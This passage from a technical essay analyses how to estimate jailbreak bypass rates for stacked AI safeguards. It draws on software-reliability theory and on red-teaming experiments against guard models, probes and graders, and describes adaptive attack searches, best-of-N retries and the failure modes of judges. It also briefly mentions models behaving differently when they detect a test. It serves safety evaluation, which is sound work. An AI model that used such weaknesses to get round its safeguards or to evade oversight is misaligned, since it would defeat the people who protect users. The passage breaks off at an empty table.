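The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, and otherwise the product is too low. If one program fails on an unknown input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

*Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example. In 99% of cases, every program handles the input correctly. The remaining 1% is spread over four harder inputs, each of which defeats between 10% and 70% of programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so multiplying the rates for two programs predicts that both will fail 0.0034% of the time. They actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times more often.

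Attacks on safeguards plausibly vary in difficulty even more than a program's inputs do. Suppose 99% of attempts are clumsy and 1% are expert. Each of three layers misses 0.1% of the clumsy attempts and 50% of the expert ones, and within each group the layers fail independently. Each layer's overall bypass rate is then about 0.6%, and multiplying the three rates gives about 1 in 4.7 million. The true rate is 1 in 800, because an eighth of the expert attempts get past all three layers. Adding the third layer only halves the true rate, whereas multiplying by its overall bypass rate would cut the estimate by a factor of 167.

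The effect occurs even when no input is very hard. In a distribution that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to expect, nearly 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. Two such programs would both fail about 145 times as often as you'd expect from multiplying their average failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority-vote system would need seventeen programs to get below 1 failure in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

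The formula averages over all the programs that teams might have written, so a particular pair may still fail on separate inputs. It also doesn't give a corrected rate, because estimating θ requires many programs written for the same job. But it does mean that separate development is not evidence of independent failure, though most people wanted to treat it as such.

### Layers that find different inputs hard

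Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same population of programs, so what is hard for one is hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If one team uses method A and another uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

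Unlike a variance, the covariance between two methods' failure rates can be negative, in which case multiplying the rates overstates how often both fail. For example, suppose two kinds of input are equally common, and method A fails on 9% of the first kind and 1% of the second, while method B does the reverse. Each fails 5% of the time overall, so multiplying gives 0.25%, but if the methods fail independently within each kind, the joint rate is 0.09%. If B instead had the same rates as A on each kind, the joint rate would be 0.41%.

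So layers can be independent, and can even do better than independence if what defeats one is easy for the other to catch. Designers try to achieve this by giving teams different programming languages or test methods, as Airbus did for the A320's flight control software. Patil makes a similar case for drawing each layer from a different field. The theory also fits the earlier pairing of a language-model judge with fixed text patterns, where multiplication was nearly right. But the model gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, so a developer who believes the covariance is about zero still has to show it.

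There are also specific reasons to expect a positive covariance for AI safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a judge from the same model family as the main model tends to be fooled by the same input, and that an input check and an output check that both read Telugu badly will miss the same Telugu attacks. In a third example, one model reads untrusted documents and passes summaries to another model that has permission to act. If an attack gets through in the summaries, the two defences provide no more protection than one.

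Improving the layers may also make their remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. Suppose two layers each miss 5% of attempts. A tenth of those misses come from a kind of attack that defeats both layers and that testers haven't discovered, and the rest are independent. About 0.7% of attempts then get past both layers. If the developer fixes all the other failures, each layer misses only 0.5%. The product of the two miss rates falls a hundredfold, from 0.25% to 0.0025%, but the share of attempts that get past both layers falls only from 0.7% to 0.5%.

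### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same 1,000,000 inputs and compared the answers with those of another version that they presumed correct. They therefore knew which of the 27 had failed on each input, which separate tests don't show.

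The versions were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. But several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. Later experiments by other researchers got the same result. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

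Littlewood and colleagues point out that the data also show a benefit from using diverse versions, although the result is often cited as a reason not to use them. Averaged over all possible groups of three, a majority vote was about ten times as reliable as a single version. With failure rates this low, independent failures would have produced a gain of nearly 500 times or more. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to a particular system. In a separate experiment with versions built to commercial standards, a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures, which is useful but far less than independent failures would give.

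The experiment with 27 programs shows that failures can be heavily dependent even when failure rates are low and separate teams write the programs. It can't show how strongly the layers of an AI stack depend on each other, because it is only one experiment and its programs all attempted the same task, whereas an input check and a refusal-trained model do different things. Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again, now that language models have made programs easy to write.

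### Why shared tests cannot rescue the product

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) turned these findings into a general argument about what anyone can know about a very reliable system.

Critical systems on civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

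Direct testing can't establish such a rate. If a ten-hour flight may fail with probability one in a billion, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester would wait 1.1 million years on average to see one failure on a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for some period without failing can give it only an even chance of lasting as long again. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help much, because the remaining faults rarely show up. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from real debugging data for one program and estimated that the last fault that needed fixing would alone take about 340,000 years to appear.

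Multiplying failure rates can estimate a system failure rate too low to test directly, but only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that run once a second and feed a majority vote. Each version fails once in a million executions, a rate that testing can measure. If the versions fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the same three rates are consistent with an hourly failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1 in 100.

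So the developer has to justify assuming that the layers fail independently, because no law of nature guarantees it. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and Littlewood and Strigini cite the variation in difficulty as a reason to expect dependence.

A developer of AI safeguards could check independence by running n shared tests that record whether each of two layers would have missed the same attempt. If the layers are independent, about n × p1 × p2 attempts get past both. With 100,000 tests and two layers that each miss 0.1% of attempts, each layer misses about 100, enough to estimate both rates well, but the expected number of joint failures is 0.1. The developer would probably see none, but would also see none 37% of the time if the joint rate were ten times the product. By the rule of three, bringing the upper bound on the joint rate down to the product takes 3/(p1 × p2) tests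 without a joint failure, or 3 million. A zero-failure test of the pair takes the same number, so a developer who has run that many tests has measured the joint rate and no longer needs the product.

Butler and Finelli warn that a smaller series of tests with no joint failures doesn't show that versions fail independently. Suppose each version in a three-version system fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the real rate was over 300 times higher. Experiments can therefore refute independence when the dependence is strong, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't confirm it when joint failures are too rare to observe.

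A mathematical model of dependence runs into the same problem. Somebody has to measure the joint failure rates it contains or, if it predicts them from rates that are easier to measure, check the prediction where it matters. A good record on earlier projects doesn't guarantee little dependence on the next one either. Littlewood and Strigini apply the uniform-prior prediction to such a record, and by that calculation ten projects with little dependence would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh is different.

 

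This argument applies beyond aircraft, but the target failure rate determines whether direct testing is feasible. A developer who needs to show only 1 in 1,000 can run 2,995 end-to-end tests, so the pessimistic conclusion about aircraft doesn't apply, although shared tests still don't reduce the number of tests needed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer test series possible, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the judge of correct answers can be trusted. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't show the rates avionics require but questions the requirement.

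### Reasons for expecting independence anyway

Engineers multiply failure rates for hardware, and Butler and Finelli don't object. They think it reasonable to treat physical faults as independent if redundant computers sit in separate cases with separate power supplies and are electrically isolated and shielded, though they admit that nobody can prove or test this independence. Reasoning about what causes faults can therefore justify assuming independence even when data can't confirm it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* attributes hardware faults to physical wear, and adds that a similar conclusion doesn't immediately follow for software.

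This kind of argument may work for some AI safeguards. A permission check that keeps a chatbot from opening a document doesn't read the user's wording, so a phrase that fools a classifier has no obvious effect on the check. But the same phrase could fool two classifiers that read the same text. Attackers, unlike wear, can also look for a weakness in each layer and combine them in one attempt, so even a good causal argument covers only attackers who don't do this.

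A second reply replaces the independence assumption with an estimate of the probability that one layer is perfect. Littlewood and Strigini's retrospective recommends collecting evidence for this, particularly where a complex system has a simple one beside it. Suppose the complex layer misses 1 attempt in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that the simple layer has any flaw. An attempt can get past both only if the flaw exists, so the probability is at most 1 in 100,000. This multiplication remains valid even if some inputs are more difficult than others, because whether the simple layer is perfect doesn't vary from one attempt to the next. However, the 1% is a degree of belief, and if the flaw exists, the actual rate of attempts getting past both layers may be 1 in 1,000. The method also suits a short permission rule much better than a classifier, which nobody expects to be perfect.

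A more routine remedy in reliability engineering is to assume that some share β of each layer's failures comes from causes that defeat every layer. The whole-stack failure rate is then roughly β times the single-layer rate, plus the small product of the layers' remaining failure rates. Patil puts β at 15% at most, based on the share of listed attack types that would work whatever features a layer inspects. With β at 15%, three layers that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together about 0.15% of the time, which is 1,500 times the rate obtained by multiplying. For shared failures to be as rare as the 1 in 1,000,000 that multiplying gives, β would have to be 1 in 10,000. Confirming this would take about 30,000 bypasses of one layer with no shared failure among them, which at a 1% failure rate means about 3 million attempts.

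*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defends multiplying the rates for a more modest purpose, finding gaps. Using invented detection rates, it calculates that three layers let through 6% of instructions that a user types directly, but 42% of instructions hidden in a retrieved document, which the input check mostly misses. Requests for documents that the user isn't allowed to read get past all three layers every time, and only a permission check stops them. These conclusions depend on which layers can detect which attacks, so they hold even if the layers' misses are substantially correlated, though the final percentages would then be wrong.

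### Other conditions on the product

Even if layers are independent, multiplying their bypass rates gives the wrong result when the rates refer to different attacks. In a simulation of four CivicShield layers, the detection rate was 70% on Patil's own scenarios modelled on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, but 47% on the real JailbreakBench. The bypass rate therefore rose from 30% to 53%. If a developer tests three layers on attacks that are too easy, and each bypass rate comes out at half its true value, the product is too low by a factor of eight. The minimum-rate ceiling also depends on a common attack distribution, because the best layer's rate limits the stack only for the attacks used to measure it.

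Multiplying the rates also requires every layer to use the same definition of a bypass. A tester may score an input check on whether it flags a prompt, a model on whether it refuses, and an output check on whether it blocks a dangerous answer. But a flag does not always lead to a block. In CivicShield, the filter, the tracker and the detector only add to a shared risk score, and the system acts when the score is high enough. Patil assumes that 30% of flagged harmless queries end in a block, which keeps false alarms down. However, the 0.045% bypass rate is based on counting an attack as stopped whenever any one layer detects it, so it and the low false-alarm rate describe different systems.

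Finally, as Alotaibi and Ahmed pointed out, one layer can change what the next one receives. CivicShield's early processing decodes disguised text before the classifiers read it, so they should perform better in the stack than their separate scores suggest. The output check is harder to measure because it has nothing to inspect when the model refuses. To measure it over all attempts, a tester needs answers from a model without refusal training, and those may be blunter and easier to recognise than the partial or disguised answers a jailbroken model gives.

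## When a test sample represents the deployed stack

A developer who runs 2,995 attempts on the assembled stack without a bypass can bound the bypass rate at 1 in 1,000 without assuming that the layers fail independently. But the bound holds only if the attempts are independent draws from the population of attempts the developer cares about, the grader recognises every bypass, and the deployed stack is still the one the testers attacked. Real tests often violate these conditions, and most violations make the stack look safer than it is.

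### Which attacks the rate describes

Software testers draw their inputs from an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the strict rule that a test case must be as likely to come up in testing as in operation. A reactor's protection software can have such a profile because the plant determines what the sensors report. AI safeguards face people who change their methods, and nobody has a reliable record of how often they use each one.

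The choice of attacks can decide the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmful requests through five safeguards in three forms: the plain request, the request with a fixed string of gibberish that an optimiser had found, and the request wrapped in fluent sentences that a search program had recombined until the model was likely to answer. The table gives the share of prompts that each safeguard blocked. The guard model is a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe text, and the probes are small classifiers that read the protected model's activations.

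| Safeguard | Plain request | Gibberish added | Fluent framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for unusual characters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Probe on an early layer | 21% | 0% | 0% |

The first filter stopped every prompt of one kind and none of the other two kinds. On a test set with equal numbers of gibberish and fluent prompts, it would score 50%, which is not its success rate on either kind.

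The guard model, which looks reliable in all three columns, failed much more often against a different attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed counted harmful answers, the fluent search succeeded against the guard in 3% of attempts. A second attack, in which another language model read the replies and rewrote the request, succeeded in 19%, even though it tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request and the fluent search tried 720. With no safeguard, the second attack succeeded 22% of the time and the fluent search 74%. So the guard cut the fluent search's success rate by a factor of about 25 but hardly affected the second attack's. (Each figure comes from a separate search, so the comparison is rough.) The guard probably classified the stock framing sentences as a jailbreak and the rewritten requests as harmless.

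If a developer knows which kinds of attempt occur and only the proportions in the test sample are off, weighting can correct the result. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to weight each class of test case by how often it occurs in operation. Suppose a stack stops all of 900 clumsy attempts but lets through 5 of 100 expert ones. The raw bypass rate is 0.5%. If experts make 1% of real attempts, the weighted rate is 0.05%, and if they make half, it is 2.5%. The weighted rate depends heavily on the 100 expert attempts, and the upper confidence bound on the expert bypass rate is about 10%. Weighting also cannot correct for a kind of attack that the test set leaves out.

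Kaur shows that without some assumption connecting the test prompts to real ones, a test series with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. A stack might fail only on requests in one language. If 1 in 100,000 test prompts is in that language, the tests will almost certainly find no failures, even if most real attackers use it. Kaur also measured text similarity and found that prompts in two public sets of harmful requests were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the queries came from ordinary users, and a good set of attacks should differ from ordinary use. Comparing test prompts with real attacks would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

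### Sampling and searching

Suppose a prompt has five features, such as its language, tone and format, with ten options for each, and exactly one of the 100,000 combinations gets past the stack. A developer who tests 2,995 random combinations has a 97% chance of seeing no bypass, and the resulting upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the bypass rate is correct. An attacker who guesses at random needs about 50,000 attempts on average. But if the attacker can tell when one feature is right, perhaps because the refusal becomes less firm, they can work out the features one at a time and need at most 50 attempts. They can then reuse the prompt or publish it.

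The bypass rate over sampled prompts measures how common successful prompts are. An attacker's success depends on how hard those prompts are to find, which random sampling doesn't measure, however large the sample. The middle-layer probe in the table blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the 300 prompts produced by a search that could check candidates against it. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pipeline of safeguards let through 0% of attempts under standard attacks and 71% under an attack designed for pipelines.

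Alotaibi and Ahmed think the analogy with reliability engineering fails here. The models of coincident failure that Eckhardt, Lee and Littlewood developed assume a fixed, possibly unknown, distribution of inputs. An attacker chooses the distribution after looking for what the layers have in common, so the joint failure rate depends on the attacker. To make a claim about such attackers, a developer has to run tests in which somebody searches for what the layers have in common.

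### From attempts to campaigns

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure gets more than one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

P(at least one bypass in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that an attacker gets through at least once is one minus the chance that every attempt fails, so a stack with a bypass rate of 1 in 1,000 is bypassed at least once in 63% of campaigns of 1,000 attempts. A target rate per attempt means little until the developer also decides how many attempts an attacker can make before account review stops them.

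The formula fails when the attempts are related. Suppose one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, so the average success rate is 1%. For 100 attempts, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance, while an attacker who tries each of the hundred requests once is certain to succeed.

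*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each request i in a campaign of different requests its own probability p_i of producing the harmful output. The campaign's risk is one minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms. Much of that risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test set may contain none of them. The paper therefore extrapolates from the highest probabilities in the test set to those expected in a larger one. In extrapolations from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that attackers don't adapt and that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests.

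*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who retries the same request in new wordings. It assumes that success probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The share of requests that have failed every time after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), far more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the paper uses in a simulation, the average success rate is 9% per attempt. The simple formula predicts that fewer than 1 request in 10,000 will fail on all 100 of its first 100 attempts, while the beta model predicts 26%, and 11% after 1,000 attempts.

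Applying the simple formula to an average rate can therefore make repeated attempts on one request look far more dangerous than they are. But a low success rate on the first attempt doesn't mean the rate will stay low, because some attacks improve faster with repetition than others. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack which makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. The fitted parameters apply only to the requests, attack, model and grader used to produce them.

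Neither model covers an attacker who improves with practice, because each attempt then depends on the earlier ones. Kaur concludes that the unit of testing has to be the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. The zero-failure formula still works if n counts campaigns. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such campaigns succeed, a developer needs 59 of them without a bypass, and the result applies to testers with similar skill, time and access.

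Fifty-nine expert campaigns are expensive, but Kaur argues that even one can be strong evidence. Suppose a team would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team can't break the system it is testing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds that much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable systems, an unsuccessful attack lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These percentages are illustrative. A developer could estimate how often the team breaks unsafe systems by having it attack a model known to have the weakness, but how often it breaks acceptable ones is harder to measure. Both estimates may be wrong if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

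### Near-copies of one request

Testers often enlarge a small set of requests by rewording each one. Different wordings of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so a test series of this kind contains less information than its size suggests. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variants of each request, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same request. With 100 requests, 30 variants of each, and an r of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 194 independent tests. If no variant gets through, the upper confidence bound is about 1.5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent tests.

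*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how the effective sample size ranges from the number of groups, when outcomes within each group are perfectly correlated, to the number of tests, when they are uncorrelated. The 3,000 tests would therefore count as between 100 and 3,000 independent observations.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough answer, because the correction comes from a formula for variances. With r again at 0.5, an exact calculation gives a bound of 1.5%, in line with this shortcut, if a few requests get through half the time and the rest never do. If the success probabilities instead follow a beta distribution, the model Kaur recommends, the exact bound is 0.75%. The shortcut can therefore be too pessimistic by a factor of two, but ignoring the clustering is too optimistic by a factor of seven or more.

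Adding more variants of each request soon stops helping. With 100 requests and r at 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, however many variants the testers write. To reach an effective sample size of 2,995 with 30 variants per request, they would need about 1,550 requests and 46,000 tests, compared with 2,995 tests if every request were unrelated.

A test series with no failures cannot be used to estimate r, because correlation cannot be measured when every outcome is the same. The developer has to assume a value for r or measure it on a weaker system, such as the model without its classifiers, and hope that the deployed stack has a similar value.

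### A grader that misses bypasses

The zero-failure test counts the bypasses that the grader notices. If the grader recognises a share s of them, each test records a bypass with probability s × p. A clean series then shows that s × p is at most about 3/n, so the bound on the true rate becomes

p ≤ 3 / (s × n)

Alotaibi and Ahmed provide one estimate of s. A person labelled 618 responses without seeing the automated grader's verdicts and judged 494 to be harmful answers. The grader had flagged 342 of these, or 69%. With s at 69%, a target of 1 in 1,000 requires 4,341 clean tests instead of 2,995.

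The 69% probably understates how well the grader does on ordinary responses, because most of the sample was responses on which it had contradicted itself or declined to judge. The human labels also came from a single person, one of the two authors. Replacing the grader's labels with the human ones raised the measured attack success rate by at most six percentage points for any safeguard. That changed little in an experiment where most attacks succeeded, but in a zero-failure test, missing a single bypass can turn a fail into a pass.

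Some of the misses came from the grader's own safety training. The grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader found that 167 of these were successful attacks. Refusals were concentrated among successful attacks, presumably because the text was harmful. A test program that records anything other than "harmful" as a pass would have counted all 167 as stopped. The same grader also changed its label 4.7% of the time when it judged an identical response twice, so a single grading is somewhat random.

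A clean series proves very little if nobody has measured s. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions, which recognised roughly a fifth of the kinds of failure present. The judge reported no failures at all in one batch, and the paper notes that such a zero can't bound the true rate without independent human labels. At s = 0.2, the rule of three's upper bound for n trials rises from 3/n to 15/n. A very good stack produces no bypasses on which to measure s, so the developer has to measure it on harmful answers from a less protected model, and those answers may be easier to recognise.

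### False alarms among rare bypasses

Graders also err in the other direction. If f is the share of harmless responses that the grader wrongly flags, then

flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, s is 69% and f is 1%. In 100,000 tests, the grader flags 69 of the 100 bypasses and 999 of the 99,900 harmless responses. Only 6% of the flags are real bypasses, and the flagged rate is more than ten times the true bypass rate. Even a perfect stack would almost certainly fail a zero-failure test with this grader, because 2,995 tests would produce about 30 false alarms.

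Rearranging the equation gives the true rate, (flagged rate − f) / (s − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with s and f estimated from human-labelled responses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator. The correction works well for common outcomes but badly for rare ones. In the example, estimating f at 0.9% instead of 1% would give a corrected bypass rate of 0.25%, two and a half times the true rate, and estimating it at 1.1% would give a negative rate. Even to estimate f to within a tenth of a percentage point, the developer would need about 38,000 human-labelled harmless responses.

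Having people check every flag takes much less work. In the example, they read 1,068 of the 100,000 responses, which removes the false alarms if their judgments are right. The 31 bypasses that the grader missed are among the 98,932 responses that nobody reads, so the factor 1/s stays in the bound.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a false alarm will be counted as a successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses produced by various attacks. One attack makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. If f were 0.1%, it would almost certainly be counted as successful even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms.

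On a set of responses that was half harmful and half harmless, the judges were often little better than chance. This overstates how badly they would grade a complete test series, because people had labelled only responses that an earlier judge had flagged, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to grade. Combining several judges did not solve the problem. Judges, like safeguards, can fail together, and for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

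### A stack that changes after the test

Suppose the developer replaces the output classifier the day after a clean test, and the new version decides differently on 1% of attempts. If the target bypass rate for the whole stack is 1 in 1,000, those attempts alone could raise the actual rate to ten times the target. The change may instead have improved the stack, but the old tests can't show which happened because they used the old classifier.

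Such changes are common and often invisible. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists many parts that a provider can alter without touching the main model, including classifiers, hidden instructions, tool access and the routing that decides which model answers. The study examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine labelled their models with versions or dates, and seven published safety measurements, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the system in use was the one measured. The study relied on public information, so the companies may well keep the necessary records themselves, but a regulator or customer cannot check whether a published bypass rate was measured on the system in use.

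A version label does not always show whether the deployed system is the one that was tested. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for successive models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the dated label stays the same and the provider considers the model unchanged, but the configuration behind it may have drifted since the evaluation. Most existing detection methods look for model swaps and average out the small variations that would reveal drift.

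The system can change during a test. One of the language-model judges in Yang's study was meant to be Claude Opus 5, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of its 112 batches. Twelve of these batches followed a refusal, but in 36 the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had handled each call. An older set of verdicts in the same study lacked this field, so nobody can tell whether the same thing happened there.

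The substitutions were also spread unevenly across the three test collections. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another. If one version had been worse, the collections themselves would have seemed to differ. A zero-failure test has the same weakness. If two versions each handle half of 3,000 attempts without a failure, the 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate applies to the mixture, and the bound for each version alone is 0.2%. If one version handled all the attempts of some kind, the test doesn't show how the other would have handled them.

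The effect can be large. A judge running Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 harmful actions, while one running the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But the version was not the only cause, because in an earlier collection, a judge also recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38. The collections differed in how they delivered the tasks and worded the instructions. Developers therefore need to record the test conditions along with the version of every layer.

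Responses can vary even if the stack hasn't changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed re-ran 700 identical prompts with random sampling switched off, and 6.3% of the responses differed from the originals because rounding varied slightly with which prompts the computer processed together. This variation is harmless for a bypass rate, which already averages over chance, but it means a single changed response is not evidence of a new version.

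### The same faults in per-layer results

Measuring the layers separately doesn't solve the problem of unrepresentative attacks. A composed estimate would change more than sixfold depending on whether the chosen attack gave the guard model's 3% or its 19%. Clustering also makes a composed estimate much less precise. In the earlier example of three layers with 1,100 tests each, independent tests gave each measured rate a relative error of about 30%. If those tests were 30 variants each of about 37 requests, with r again at 0.5, the error would almost quadruple, to roughly 120%, and the product of three such rates would be nearly meaningless. However, a single layer lets through enough attempts for the developer to estimate r.

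Grader error matters less for layers such as input filters, which either block a prompt or don't, so nobody has to judge a response. But a block rate can greatly overstate the protection a layer adds. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. Almost as many attacks succeeded with the probe as without it, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

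Separate measurements have a real advantage when part of the stack changes. After an update to one layer, a developer who relies on end-to-end tests has to repeat the whole series, while one who relies on a composed estimate can retest the new layer and keep the other results, if the other layers don't depend on it. In the same experiment, the two text filters and the guard model blocked exactly the same shares of prompts on Llama 2 as on the first model, because they never read the model's activations. The middle-layer probe does read them, and its block rate on fluent prompts went from 0% to 49%, so when the main model changes, the probe has to be retested too.

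## Experiments comparing composed estimates with whole-stack results

A developer can check a composed estimate by calculating it for a stack and then testing the same stack as a whole. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for chat models under attack, and Yang did something similar for gates that check an agent's actions. In most of their comparisons the composed estimate was too low, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a large factor. But the safeguards in both studies fail far more often than a developer would accept in a released product, which limits what the results can show about good stacks.

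### Seven safeguards and three quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, an older open-weight chat model. Five can block a prompt: the filters for improbable text and for unusual characters, the guard model, and the two probes. The other two change how the model answers. A priming prompt adds instructions that make refusal more likely. An aggregator makes four copies of each prompt with some characters swapped, runs the model on all four, checks whether most of the answers refuse or comply, and returns one from the majority.

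For each of the 100 harmful requests, the fluent search described earlier produced one wording tailored to the safeguard being tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times from different random starting points, giving 300 results for each safeguard or stack. A result counts as a bypass if the chosen wording drew a harmful answer, so the bypass rates are per search and would be lower for single prompts. They deliberately chose a weakly defended model, because nobody can tell whether two layers fail together if they hardly ever fail.

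Experiments of this kind can measure three different rates. Joint vulnerability is the share of requests on which separate searches beat each layer, using a different prompt for each layer. Joint failure is the share of prompts that get past both layers when both receive the same prompt. The whole-stack bypass rate, as used here, is the share of requests on which a search against the assembled layers succeeds.

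None of these measures determines the others. Suppose one search gets a request past the filter for improbable text by using smooth, ordinary sentences, and another gets the same request past the guard model by making it look innocent in odd, stilted wording. The request counts towards joint vulnerability, but joint failure could still be zero, because the guard may block the smooth version and the filter may block the odd one. Joint failure can also be high while joint vulnerability is low, for instance if two layers let through the same prompts from some common source but the separate searches succeed on different requests.

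The whole-stack rate can be lower than joint vulnerability because the same prompt has to get past every layer. The rate can also be higher, because a search against the assembled stack may find a prompt that the separate searches missed, and because one layer can change another's input.

### What the layers had in common

Among the fifteen pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation between the results of separate searches ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are not clear evidence of strong dependence between the layers, because repeated runs of the same search were about as correlated when the model had no safeguard at all. Alotaibi and Ahmed found an average correlation of 0.62 between pairs of those runs, based on three estimates that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026.

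Much of the agreement between layers arose because some requests are easy to get past the model and others are hard. Adjusting for how easily each request got past the unprotected model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The layers were still not independent, but the experiment could not show that this dependence came from the way the safeguards work.

The test of joint failure used the same 800 prompts for every safeguard, 100 from each of eight searches. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so both passed on the unprotected model's answer every time. This gave the two safeguards a correlation of exactly 1, which could suggest that they always fail together. Four of the seven safeguards left at least 770 of the 800 answers unchanged. A correlation between layers that change so few answers reflects the behavior of the model behind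 them. Testers can notice this only by scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts, as Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend.

### The assembled stack

Their composed estimate is the whole stack's joint vulnerability, the share of requests on which the separate searches beat every layer, rather than a product of rates. Because it already accounts for the tendency of some requests to beat several layers, it should be more accurate than a product that assumes independence.

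The guard model blocked so much of this attack that it hid the effect of the other layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the stack with and without the guard model, and also attacked four pairs of layers. They then repeated the main comparisons on the more cautious Llama 2.

| Model and layers | Whole-stack bypass rate | Composed estimate | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
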